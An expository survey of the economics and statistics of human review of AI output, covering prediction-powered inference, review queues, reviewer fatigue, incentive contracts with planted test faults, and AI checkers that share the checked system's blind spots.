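A machine score for every output can make a small human sample more informative. Suppose a scorer marks 8% of 10,000 outputs as faulty. People check a random 400 of the 10,000 and find faults in 10%, but the scorer had marked only 7% of those 400. The scorer was three points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 11%. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is right on average even if the scorer is biased, because the human sample measures the bias.

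The principal then has to decide how many of each kind of label to buy. Write *s* for the spread of the machine scores and *r* for the residual spread, which is how much the difference between the human and machine scores varies (both are standard deviations). With *n* machine labels at a cost of *m* each and *k* human labels at *c* each, the variance of the estimate is

s²/n + r²/k

This is exact for a *calibrated* score, one that equals the average human verdict among outputs with that score. Another dollar of machine labels reduces the variance by s²/(n²·m), and another dollar of human labels by r²/(k²·c). The best mix makes the two equal:

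k/n = (r/s) · √(m/c)

Human labels also take up a share of spending equal to r·√c/(r·√c + s·√m). When the residual spread is half the spread of the machine scores, and people would need 1,000 labels without a machine score, the same precision takes:

| Machine cost relative to human cost | Human labels | Machine labels | Human share of items | Human share of spending | Total cost compared with human labels only |
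|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 240 | 4,800 | 5% | 83% | 29% |
| 1/10,000 | 204 | 40,800 | 0.5% | 98% | 21% |

The share of candidates reviewed falls by 90%, but the number of human labels falls by only 15%. Even if machine labels were free, the principal would still need 200 human labels, because the machine score can't explain the residual.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best fixed rate of human labelling for any score, a rate that reduces to this ratio when the score is calibrated. It also shows that the principal should buy only human labels if the score's average squared error is more than c/(c + m) of the variance in human labels. If a machine score costs 1/100 as much as a human label, the cutoff is 99%, so even quite a poor score can be worth using, though it won't save much.

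### How much machine scores have saved

The saving depends on how closely the machine scores follow human judgment. When machine scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the scores and the labels. If the residual is half as widely spread as the machine scores, the correlation is 0.89 and the saving is 80%. Most measured scores do far worse than this.

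*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the correlation on six sets of machine translations, with 25 to 35 automatic metrics for each. The goal was to estimate how much better one translation system was than another, so the relevant correlation was between the difference in human scores and the difference in machine scores. It averaged 0.17 to 0.25, which implies a typical saving of only about 3% to 6%, though the best metrics saved more. At a correlation of 0.2 and a cost ratio of 1/100, people should label about half of the items, according to the formula.

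Giving both systems the same texts to translate made a bigger difference. With different texts, the variance of a human-only comparison was 16% to 181% higher, so reaching the same precision would have taken up to 2.8 times as many labels. A weak metric was still safe to use with a human correction. When Gao and colleagues relied on one language-model judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% with the correction. However, very small samples are risky. In simulations with 20 human labels, the standard test found a difference where none existed in 7% to 12% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

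General-purpose judges can be weak too. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If GPT-5.2 and the people each split their verdicts evenly between two options, the correlation would be 0.37, and using the model's verdicts would reduce the number of human checks needed by about 13%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a model used as a judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They found smaller reductions in practice. This limit is likely to apply to the newest models, because there is often no stronger model to judge them.

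Angelopoulos and colleagues report larger savings. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in a set of chatbot comparisons, using expensive labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash and cheap ones from a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's. Combining the two gave a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that Gemini's labels alone would have required. This shows that a small model can reduce the labeling needed from a larger one, but it is only indirect evidence about human time.

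Their method also used more of the expensive labels on outputs whose cheap score was likely to be wrong. An output with a 10% chance of getting an expensive label counts ten times when it gets one, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Reviewers who check risky outputs to prevent harm don't need this weighting. On a question-answering task with real human labels, the method did better than human labels alone. But choosing outputs this way added little to sampling at a fixed rate, because the scorer's stated uncertainty didn't vary much between outputs.

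Before committing to a large study, a principal can estimate the saving by having people label perhaps 200 outputs and comparing their verdicts with the machine's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for planning such a study, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers the case of several automatic raters with different costs.

None of this helps much with rare faults that the scorer misses. Suppose an automatic monitor flags one transcript in 500 for serious misbehaviour and gives all the others the same passing score. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts contis a missed case, people would have to read a random sample of about 30,000 and find none. That would take 500 hours at a minute each, and running the monitor on more transcripts wouldn't reduce the time.

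## What happens when output grows faster than the supply of reviewers?

When reviewers fall behind, work often waits for them instead of being released unreviewed. For example, a patch may wait in a queue until an engineer approves it. If the engineer misses a fault, the same team may have to repair the patch weeks later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory in *Queue & AI* to work out how these delays and repairs build up.

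### How long work waits

In their model, tasks arrive at random and a team handles them one at a time. People can do a whole task by hand, or an AI system can write a draft at almost no human cost. A reviewer then spends time on the draft, and a fault that escapes review returns as rework. *Utilisation*, written ρ here, is the amount of human work arriving divided by the amount the team can do. For a single reviewer, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

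wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × τ

where τ is the average human time per task, including any rework. The first factor measures congestion. It is 4 at 80% utilisation and 19 at 95%, because a team that is nearly always busy has few spare hours in which to clear a backlog. A team at 80% needs only 19% more work to reach 95%, and its average wait then becomes almost five times as long. With 25% more work, the backlog grows without limit.

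The second factor measures how much tasks differ in length, which matters because one long task delays every task behind it. The *squared coefficient of variation*, v, is the variance of task times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every task takes the same time.

The formula also assumes that tasks don't arrive in clusters. An agent that works overnight and delivers 30 patches at 9 a.m. creates a longer queue than one that delivers them through the day, even if the reviewer's weekly workload is the same.

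### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand, and task times vary little (v = 0.10). With AI, each draft takes half an hour to review, and 15% of drafts contain a fault that escapes review and takes about two hours and 20 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but task times vary much more (v = 1.25).

| Utilisation when working by hand | Wait by hand (hours) | Wait with AI (hours) |
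|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 76% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 4.0 |

Below 76%, AI shortens the average task but lengthens the queue. Above 76%, the team is so close to overload that saving nine minutes a task outweighs the occasional long repair. In general, AI shortens the wait if

(1 + v_A)/(1 + v_H) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

where A stands for the AI route and H for work by hand. The left side compares how unpredictable the two routes are. The right side is the extra unpredictability that the time saving can offset, and it grows quickly as the team working by hand approaches full capacity.

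The harm in this example is small. These waits cover only the time before someone starts on the task. If we add the time for the work itself, the AI route is slower only between about 48% and 67% utilisation, by little more than a minute.

Rarer but longer repairs increase waiting times far more. Suppose only 3% of drafts contain an escaped fault, but each takes 11 hours and 40 minutes to repair. The average task time is still 51 minutes, but at 50% utilisation the wait is two hours with AI, compared with 33 minutes by hand. The queue is longer with AI than by hand until utilisation reaches about 96%. A manager who looked only at average task time couldn't tell these two cases apart. A month of records wouldn't help much either if the worst repairs come up only a few times a year.

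### Can AI rescue an overloaded team?

If more work arrives than people can do by hand, the team needs the AI route to take less human time in total. With *r* hours of review, a probability *p* that a fault escapes, and an average of *R* hours of rework, the condition is

r + p × R < τ_H

The speed of drafting doesn't appear in it. Even when the condition holds, the team has to use AI for enough of its tasks. If *m* tasks arrive per hour and one reviewer handles them, the share that must go through AI is more than

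(m·τ_H − 1)/(m·(τ_H − τ_A))

With the numbers from the main example and 1.1 tasks an hour, that share is 61%. With 1.2 tasks an hour, the reviewer can't keep up even if every task goes through AI. Even when AI lets the reviewer keep up, waits can be long. At 1.1 tasks an hour with AI on every task, the average wait is nearly 14 hours.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a team may seem to pass this test because someone else does the repairs. If customers or another department deal with the faults the team missed, the team records 30 minutes a task instead of 51.

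### Busy reviewers check less

In a queue, an hour spent on one draft delays every task behind it. This raises θ, the value of a review hour in the earlier review-time formula. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the added delay from a little more review grows with 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is utilisation. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% therefore makes that added delay at least 16 times as large, unless reviewers cut back on review time.

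They do cut back, because a higher θ raises the risk at which a draft is worth checking and shortens every check above it. In the earlier example, an hour of review removed 86% of faults (κ = 2) and an escaped error cost the equivalent of 20 reviewer hours (L = 20). If congestion raises θ from 1 to 3, the threshold for review rises from 2.5% to 7.5%:

| Risk of a fault | Review at θ = 1 | Review at θ = 3 | Review at θ = 3 if half the loss is the team's own rework |
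|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 minutes | None | 9 minutes |
| 10% | 42 minutes | 9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 20% | 62 minutes | 29 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 40% | 83 minutes | 50 minutes | 71 minutes |

The reviewers here weigh each check against the work it delays, so they aren't careless. But busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, are often risky too. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, drafts become riskier on average while the number arriving stays the same. Reviewers need more time, the queue lengthens, and the threshold for review rises from 11% to 33%.

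Bartolucci and Vivo write that θ plausibly rises with workload but does not have to, because shorter reviews also change the amount of work. The model can have more than one stable outcome for the same team. Reviewers may check a lot and have little work come back, or check little and spend their time on repairs.

Bartolucci and Vivo keep the cost of an escaped error fixed as θ rises, although in their model the error returns to the same busy team, whose hours have become more valuable. The last column of the table includes this effect. If 10 of the 20 hours lost are the team's own rework, tripling θ raises the total loss from 20 to 40 and the threshold only to 3.75%. If the entire loss is rework, the threshold stays at 2.5% however busy the team gets.

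A team that repairs its own mistakes therefore has much less reason to skip checks than the original result implies. If an output has a 10% risk of a fault that takes ten hours to repair, the first minute of review saves two minutes of later work on average, so skipping it would make the queue longer. Congestion is a much stronger reason to check less when the harm falls on customers or another team.

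The model also takes the number of arriving tasks as given, which makes sense for customer complaints but less so for patches from an agent. A software team can stop its agents from starting new work while 20 patches are still waiting for review. The only output it loses is output that would have had to wait in a queue.

### Tired reviewers

So far, a reviewer's 200th check of the day has been as good as the first. Suppose instead that someone who checks *k* outputs a day catches each fault with probability 0.9·e^(−k/100), and that 5% of outputs are faulty:

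| Outputs checked in a day | Chance of catching each fault | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 12% | 1.2 |
| 300 | 4% | 0.7 |

The reviewer catches the most faults at 100 outputs a day, and catches fewer at 300 than at 50. Whatever the exact relationship between workload and the chance of catching a fault, the number caught peaks where reviewing 1% more outputs lowers that chance by 1%.

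This result holds only if a heavy workload makes every check worse, as it would if the reviewer hurried all day. If the reviewer starts fresh and gradually tires, only the later checks get worse, so the total never falls. The order of review then matters a great deal. With the same rate of decline, a reviewer who reads 200 routine outputs before reaching a dangerous one has a 12% chance of catching a fault in it, compared with about 90% for someone who reads it first.

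Human-factors research has found that accuracy declines, but not always enough to produce a peak in the number of errors caught. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, but the rate hardly changed after that. Someone who watched for two hours therefore noticed far more jumps than someone who stopped after 30 minutes.

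Hurrying reviewers seems to do more harm. In a small pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked radiologists to read scans in half their usual time. The rate of major errors rose from about 10% to 27%. That implies the radiologists produced about 60% more readings without a major error per hour, but also more than five times as many with one. Whether that is better depends on what would have happened to the scans they otherwise wouldn't have read.

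*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that people tend to monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. When a reviewer has a long queue, the other items in it compete for attention all day.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found in a simulation that sending every agent action to a tiring reviewer was less safe than sending only some. The simulation assumed a fatigue curve that nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers.

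### Hiring people or buying more AI capacity

A firm that can hire has to decide how much of its budget to spend on people and how much on AI. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models this choice for a software company. AI use is measured in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. With his illustrative values, the output of *N* engineers who each use *T* million tokens a month is proportional to

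N × T^0.4 × e^(−0.008·T)

The middle factor is the benefit of using more AI, which grows ever more slowly. The last is the loss from having more machine output to check and correct. Output per engineer peaks at 0.4/0.008, or 50 million tokens a month:

| Tokens per engineer per month | Output, compared with the peak |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 72% |
| 25 million | 93% |
| 50 million | 100% |
| 100 million | 88% |
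| 200 million | 52% |

Beyond the peak, generating more tokens reduces output even if the tokens are free. Near the peak, the exact number of tokens matters little, since using half as many reduces output by only 7%.

The best way to split a budget between engineers and tokens depends on the price of tokens. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month and the firm has $1 million to spend. If a million tokens cost $5, the firm should hire about 66 engineers and give each 48 million tokens, at $240 per engineer. If a million tokens cost $300, it should hire about 49 and give each 17.5 million, at around $5,300 per engineer.

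The first case is closer to ordinary practice. Montes de Oca cites typical spending of $150 to $250 per developer per month, or 1% to 2% of the cost of employing one. At that price, almost the whole budget should go to people, because the firm can easily afford all the AI output its engineers can absorb. Making review easier is worth more than making tokens cheaper. If the loss per token halved, output per engineer would peak at 100 million tokens, and the peak would be 32% higher.

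Unpredictable bills complicate the choice between employing more engineers and giving each one more tokens. Suppose a firm employs 50 engineers, each engineer's token bill typically varies by $6,000 a month, and the firm wants no more than a 5% chance of overspending. It has to hold back about $70,000. Each extra engineer adds to this reserve, so in the model a firm with more volatile use should employ fewer engineers and give each more tokens. If bills vary more when planned use is higher, the firm should instead keep about the same number of engineers and give them fewer tokens. A company could check which case applies from its own usage records.

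The formula has a peak, but its location is much less certain. Montes de Oca, who works at the company EnFi, set it by assuming that the heaviest sustained users are near the most productive level. He did not observe output falling beyond that level. He also assumed that engineers are identical and all review their own AI output. A firm with dedicated reviewers would need to choose their number separately, and the queueing formula would be a better guide for that.

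### Verification across the whole economy

One firm can hire reviewers from another, but an economy has to train them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the human capacity to verify AI output, rather than a shortage of intelligence, will limit what the economy gains from AI. They rank all tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1, and give each task two costs:

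cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/S

K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge, w is the reviewer's wage, and S is reviewers' experience. The feedback time, t, is how long it takes to find out whether an output was right, which can be milliseconds for code and years for an investment. Firms automate a task when the cost to automate it is below w, and can afford to verify it when the cost to verify it is below a budget, B. Computing power grows quickly and reviewers' experience doesn't, so the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify.

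Output growing faster than the supply of reviewers doesn't by itself reduce the verified share of automated work. Suppose people can verify 60% of tasks, and this share is the same for tasks that are easy to automate and tasks that are hard to automate. If AI systems can do 40% of all tasks, then 24% are automated and verified, and 16% are automated and unverified. If AI systems become able to do 80%, both figures double, to 48% and 32%, but the verified share of automated work is still 60%. That share falls only if the newly automated tasks are harder to verify, or if reviewers become scarcer or less skilled.

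Catalini and colleagues expect both. Agents are taking on longer tasks, whose results take longer to appear. And people learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs removes the training of future reviewers. In the model, experience settles at

S = (routine work + deliberate practice)/d

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If routine work halves and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much. This would be slow. If experience fades by 10% a year, half of the decline takes about seven years.

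In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini says "the ladder is breaking." As evidence, he and his co-authors cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. These figures show that fewer young people are getting such jobs, but they don't yet show that reviewers are getting worse.

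The formula for experience also leaves out what people learn from reviewing. An engineer who reads and corrects 500 patches a year presumably learns something about code, though perhaps less than by writing them. If people learned as much from reviewing as from doing the work, moving them to reviewing wouldn't reduce their experience.

The effect of wages is uncertain too. Catalini and colleagues hold the wage fixed in their main results, so experienced reviewers verify more cheaply. But they suggest elsewhere that wages may rise more than proportionally with experience. If so, their cost formula implies that a loss of experience would make verification cheaper.

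### Why firms release work they haven't checked

A firm may find a check too expensive even when it would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Suppose an agent saves $50 a task but has a 2% chance of causing $5,000 of harm, an average of $100 a task. A check costs $30 and catches every fault. The task then produces a net gain of $20 with the check and a net loss of $50 without it.

If the firm pays for only a fifth of the harm, its expected loss is $20. It gains $30 without the check and $20 with it, so it skips the check. In this example, the firm will check only if it pays for at least 30% of the harm. Catalini and colleagues conclude that strict liability or compulsory insurance would increase verification, while weak enforcement leads firms to release risky work and leave others with the damage.

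Unlike this example, their model counts only verified work by agents as productive, so an unchecked output adds nothing even when it is correct. Under the all-or-none inspection rule, by contrast, leaving reliable and low-risk outputs unread was the cheapest policy. The harm from unverified work therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are, not just on how much of it there is.

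### Checkers that share the same errors

Firms can also use AI to check AI, which lowers the cost of verification as computing gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may accept the first system's plausible mistakes.

Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty. A checker that misses a fifth of the faults leaves 2% of outputs faulty. If shared blind spots make it miss four fifths, 8% remain faulty, and a firm that doesn't know this may still believe the figure is 2%. Replacing a human reviewer who misses 30% of faults with this checker would raise the share of faulty outputs from 3% to 8%. Using both would reduce it to 2.4%, provided that the person's oversights are unrelated to the checker's.

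The danger therefore comes mainly from using such a checker as a reason to drop human review. The size of that danger is unknown. In the model, a penalty for shared errors makes AI systems drift from people's intentions much faster, but Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty is large rather than estimating it.

### Will review capacity keep up?

Catalini and colleagues discuss several economists who reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. Pascual Restrepo (2025) expects AI to take over every task that growth depends on, which would include verification if growth depends on it. Growth would then follow computing power rather than human time. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% after accounting for tasks that are hard for AI to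 learn because they depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. If he is right, there will be less output to verify. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) expect human judgment to become more valuable as AI tools improve, which would reward people for acquiring it.

Catalini and colleagues take the path of wages, verification budgets and computing power as given. This rules out some of the ways an economy would normally respond to a shortage of reviewers, such as having people who no longer do a task check it instead. In GDPval, assessing an output took 109 minutes and producing one took 404. If everyone who did such tasks switched to reviewing, they could check about 3.7 times as much work as they used to produce, assuming none of it needed redoing. This increase would happen only once, so output that doubled every year would use up the extra capacity in less than two years.

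Better tools could keep raising review capacity. Catalini and colleagues suggest software that condenses an agent's long record of actions into something an expert can judge quickly, and tamper-proof logs that record which model and data produced a result. They also propose realistic simulations in which junior staff can practise. But they note that if a simulation can reproduce a task perfectly, an AI system can probably learn the task from it too. Such practice can bring people up to the current limit of knowledge but not beyond it.

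Firms may also spend more on verification. In an extension of the model, a firm that bears some of the losses from failures raises its verification budget as it deploys more agents, because it has more to lose. The main results assume a fixed budget, so the forecast that the verified share will shrink doesn't account for this increase.

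## Why would a reviewer look carefully when most outputs are good?

The models so far assume that reviewers carry out the checks a principal has planned. But checking carefully takes the reviewer effort, and it changes the result only if the AI system made a mistake. When most outputs are good, the principal also has trouble telling whether a reviewer spent an hour on one or glanced at it and approved it.

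### Paying for correct output

Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer one unit of effort and catches any fault, while a glance costs nothing and catches none. The AI system is wrong with probability *p*. The principal can't observe effort, so the reviewer gets a bonus, *R*, whenever the final output is correct. A careful reviewer always earns the bonus and is left with R − 1. A careless one earns it whenever the AI system was right, for an average of (1 − p) × R. Careful checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

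p × R ≥ 1, so R ≥ 1/p

The effort costs the reviewer only one unit, but the bonus has to be 5 units when the AI system is wrong 20% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 2% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time. The principal pays this bonus on every output.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) describe this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p whenever pay is linear in accuracy. Both results are theoretical.

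A better AI system can therefore leave the principal worse off. If an escaped error costs 1,000 units, the choice looks like this:

| AI system wrong | Average loss per output without review | Bonus per output for careful review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 5 | Review |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | No review |
| 0.2% | 2 | 500 | No review |

When the fault rate falls from 20% to 2%, the principal's cost rises from 5 units to 20, because careful review has become too expensive to buy. The cost peaks at a fault rate of about 3%, and below that, further improvement lowers it. If the principal could observe effort and pay for it directly, one unit would buy a worthwhile check in every row. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways firms may react: delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps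 people engaged.

The result assumes the reviewer never has to pay anything back. If the reviewer were fined 500 units for each escaped error, a wage of one unit would be enough to motivate careful review even at a fault rate of 0.2%. Few reviewers would accept those terms, since real checks miss some faults.

Conscience helps, but its effect can weaken in the same way as faults become rarer. A reviewer who values preventing a fault at 30 units will check without any bonus when 20% of outputs are faulty. At 2%, that reviewer values the check at only 0.6 units, which is less than the effort it takes. Reviewers who take pride in checking thoroughly, whether or not they find a fault, would keep checking.

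Motivating review costs much less if people can tell where the AI system is weak. Suppose it is wrong 2% of the time overall, but all its faults are in one recognisable tenth of its outputs. The fault rate in that tenth is 20%, so a bonus of 5 on those outputs is enough, and the average cost per output falls from 50 units to 0.5. Halving the effort of a check also halves the bonus it requires. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier.

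### Judging many outputs together

Spot checks don't solve the problem, because they leave the average payment unchanged. If the principal verifies one output in ten and pays a bonus only for those that prove correct, each bonus has to be ten times as large.

Yin and colleagues also show that payment must rise without limit as *p* falls under any rule based only on accuracy, though perhaps only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. Between fault rates of 20% and 0.2%, that logarithm roughly quadruples, while 1/p grows a hundredfold. But their proof requires a single payment rule to work at every fault rate. A principal who knows the fault rate can avoid the increase by paying a bonus for a whole batch only if every output in it is correct. The bonus per output then has to be

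1/(1 − (1 − p)^n)

where *n* is the number of outputs in the batch. At a fault rate of 2%, this is 50 units for a single output, 5.5 each for a batch of ten, and 1.15 each for a batch of 100. A reviewer who skipped all 100 checks would lose the bonus 87% of the time, so a modest bonus is enough.

The principal then has to find out about a fault in any of the 100 outputs, perhaps by waiting for complaints. The batch also has to grow to about 1,000 outputs if the AI system improves to a fault rate of 0.2%. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of faults would still lose the bonus for a batch of 100 about 18% of the time.

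### Paying for faults found

Paying a bounty for each fault the reviewer finds costs far less on average than paying a bonus for each correct output. The bounty has to be as large as the bonus, 1/p, but the principal pays it only when there is a fault to find. At a fault rate of 2%, the principal pays a bounty of 50 units on one output in 50, which averages one unit per output. At 0.2%, the bounty rises to 500 units, but the average is still one unit. The result on accuracy-based pay doesn't cover bounties, because a bounty depends on whether the AI system's original output was wrong.

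The economists Fahn and Li make a similar argument about promotions. Employers reward visible documents, while checking takes effort and is largely invisible, so they suggest counting "catching a subtle error" toward promotion.

Bounties make income unpredictable when faults are rare. At a fault rate of 0.2%, someone who carefully checks 1,000 outputs has a 14% chance of earning nothing. The principal also has to raise the bounty whenever the AI system improves, because if the fault rate halves and the bounty stays the same, a careful check earns only half what the effort is worth. Reviewers may also report trivial points as faults, so somebody has to judge their reports.

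As in Qi and Wang's model, a reviewer's effort depends on the fault rate they believe in, not the true rate. If 2% of outputs are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1% are, they need a bounty of 100 units instead of 50 to review carefully.

### Planting known faults

Yin and colleagues propose mixing in outputs that the principal knows to be wrong, and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. If these test faults make up a share ρ of outputs and the bonus is *b*, a careful check earns ρ × *b* on average, so the incentive to check no longer depends on the AI system's own fault rate. With test faults in 5% of outputs, a bonus of 20 units is enough to make careful checking worthwhile, and it costs an average of one unit per output.

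In their general version, the reviewer chooses effort *e* so that

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is the value of the bonus to the reviewer, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching a fault, and c′(e) is how much that extra effort burdens the reviewer. The reviewer puts in more effort when there are more tests or the bonus is larger.

Data-labelling companies have long included questions with known answers, but a reviewer who simply approves the AI system's output passes this test whenever the system is right. Suppose 5% of outputs are ordinary questions with known answers, and the AI system is wrong on 2% of them. Careful checking then makes a difference on only one output in 1,000, so the bonus would have to be 1,000 units instead of 20.

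Reviewers must also be unable to recognise the tests before checking them. If they think an ordinary-looking output has only a 1% chance of being a test, the bonus has to rise from 20 to 100, and if they can spot every test, no bonus is large enough. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI system's real mistakes or altering its outputs. Real mistakes look natural but are limited in number, while altered outputs are easier to produce at scale but may contain signs that reveal the test.

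On survey data about approval of presidential candidates' messages, the method matched the precision of other ways of sampling and paying for labels while spending about 80% less money. On protein data, it spent about 70% less. It still did better than the other methods when the simulated reviewers underestimated how often tests occurred by a fifth, or valued the bonus at only 25% to 75% of what the principal assumed.

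However, these reviewers were all simulated and chose their effort according to the model. So the experiments show how much the principal could save if people respond to test faults as the theory predicts, but not whether people respond that way.

### Working by hand, trusting the AI system or checking it

The person who checks an output often also decides whether to use AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. If the worker finds a mistake, they redo the task themselves. Workers differ in how much effort the task takes them without AI and in their checking ability, α, which determines how many mistakes they find with a given effort.

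In the paper's main example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker. Working through the equations with those values gives:

| Effort by hand (units) | Checking ability (α) | Worker's choice | AI faults caught | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | By hand | – | 75% |
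| 1.0 | 0.36 | AI with a check | 35% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | AI with a check | 61% | 81% |
| 1.3 | 0.10 | By hand | – | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | AI without a check | 0% | 65% |

The workers in the first two rows are almost equally good at checking, but one does everything by hand and the other delegates everything. The switch is sudden because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

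A sudden change in behaviour can have little effect on results. The success rate falls by only about one point between the first two rows, but by ten between the last two, where a worker who is poor at checking finds the task slightly more tiring and stops doing it by hand. The employer may lose a good deal from this choice, since failures usually harm employers more than workers.

A better AI system can cause the same fall. If its success rate rises from 65% to 67%, the worker in the fourth row also starts delegating without checks, and their success rate drops from 75% to 67%. In this model, the worker knows how good the AI system is and stops checking because the saved effort is worth more to them than the extra successes.

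Huang and colleagues suggest that employers reward checking directly where they can observe it. But rewards have limited value for a worker who is bad at checking. Even with the greatest effort the model allows, the worker in the last row would catch 17% of the AI system's faults and succeed about 69% of the time, less often than when working by hand. Training or a return to manual work would help more. Also, an employer may only be able to see how long a document was open, which is a poor measure of attention.

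Huang and colleagues apply their equations to one clinician's readings of chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI, while the AI system alone matched them in 36.8%. From this, they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI system's errors but corrected only about 4%, because redoing a case by hand often fails too. However, the difference between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single case, and they present the exercise to illustrate how to fit the model, not to test its predictions.

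### Reviewers who let AI write the review

AI can also help a reviewer look careful. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models academics who decide whether to accept an invitation to review a paper and, if they accept, whether to read it or have AI write the report. In the baseline example, accepting costs a reviewer 0.08 units before any reading, and a report that looks careful earns 0.25 in reputation. An AI report earns a fraction γ of that, depending on how convincing it is. Accepting and letting AI do the work therefore becomes worthwhile when

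0.25 × γ ≥ 0.08, so γ ≥ 0.32

Below this threshold, only conscientious reviewers accept, and all of them read the paper. Above it, everyone accepts, and the share who make a real effort drops to 12.5%. With two reviewers per paper, the chance that neither is careful rises from zero to 77%.

Nobody stops reading at the threshold. The careful 12.5% are the same people who accepted before, and the others now accept too. An editor who could identify the careful reviewers could keep inviting them and lose nothing at first. As AI reports become even more convincing, some of these reviewers stop reading.

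Hakobyan recommends that editors screen for AI-written reports and accept a larger share of papers. Screening makes the remaining reviews more informative, which gives authors more reason to polish their papers. Hakobyan requires that the new policy leave authors no worse off, so the editor has to make up for this extra work with a better chance of acceptance.

That advice depends heavily on reviewers not expecting the screening. In Hakobyan's baseline, a detected reviewer loses the reputational reward and incurs a penalty of 0.05. If AI reports earn half the usual reward (γ = 0.5) and reviewers know the detection rate is about 26%, they would no longer gain by accepting and letting AI write the report. Only careful reviewers would then accept, as before. An editor who can announce credible screening may therefore have much less need to change the acceptance rate.

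The model's figures are illustrative, but there is some experimental evidence that reviewers respond to incentives. In 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor reported an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Shorter deadlines and a $100 payment for meeting them made referees faster, with little or no effect on the quality of their reports. The journal paid for speed, which it could observe easily, so the experiment doesn't show whether paying referees could make them read more carefully.

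### Buying a second opinion

A principal may also need to motivate whoever supplies the AI output. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who buys code from an AI service and can't see whether it used a powerful model or a cheap one. The customer can check that the code compiles at almost no cost, and can also pay an expert to inspect it. The contract sets which results of the first check will lead to an inspection, and how much the service earns in each case.

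In one example, good work is worth 2 units to the customer and costs the service 1 to produce, while bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing. The two look the same on the first check, and an inspection costs 1. To get good work, the customer has to pay the service 1 and the inspector 1, which uses up the work's entire value.

A more informative first check could make the inspection unnecessary. Suppose good code always compiles and bad code compiles only 20% of the time. Then paying 1.25 for any code that compiles is just enough to make good work worthwhile for the service, and the customer keeps 0.75.

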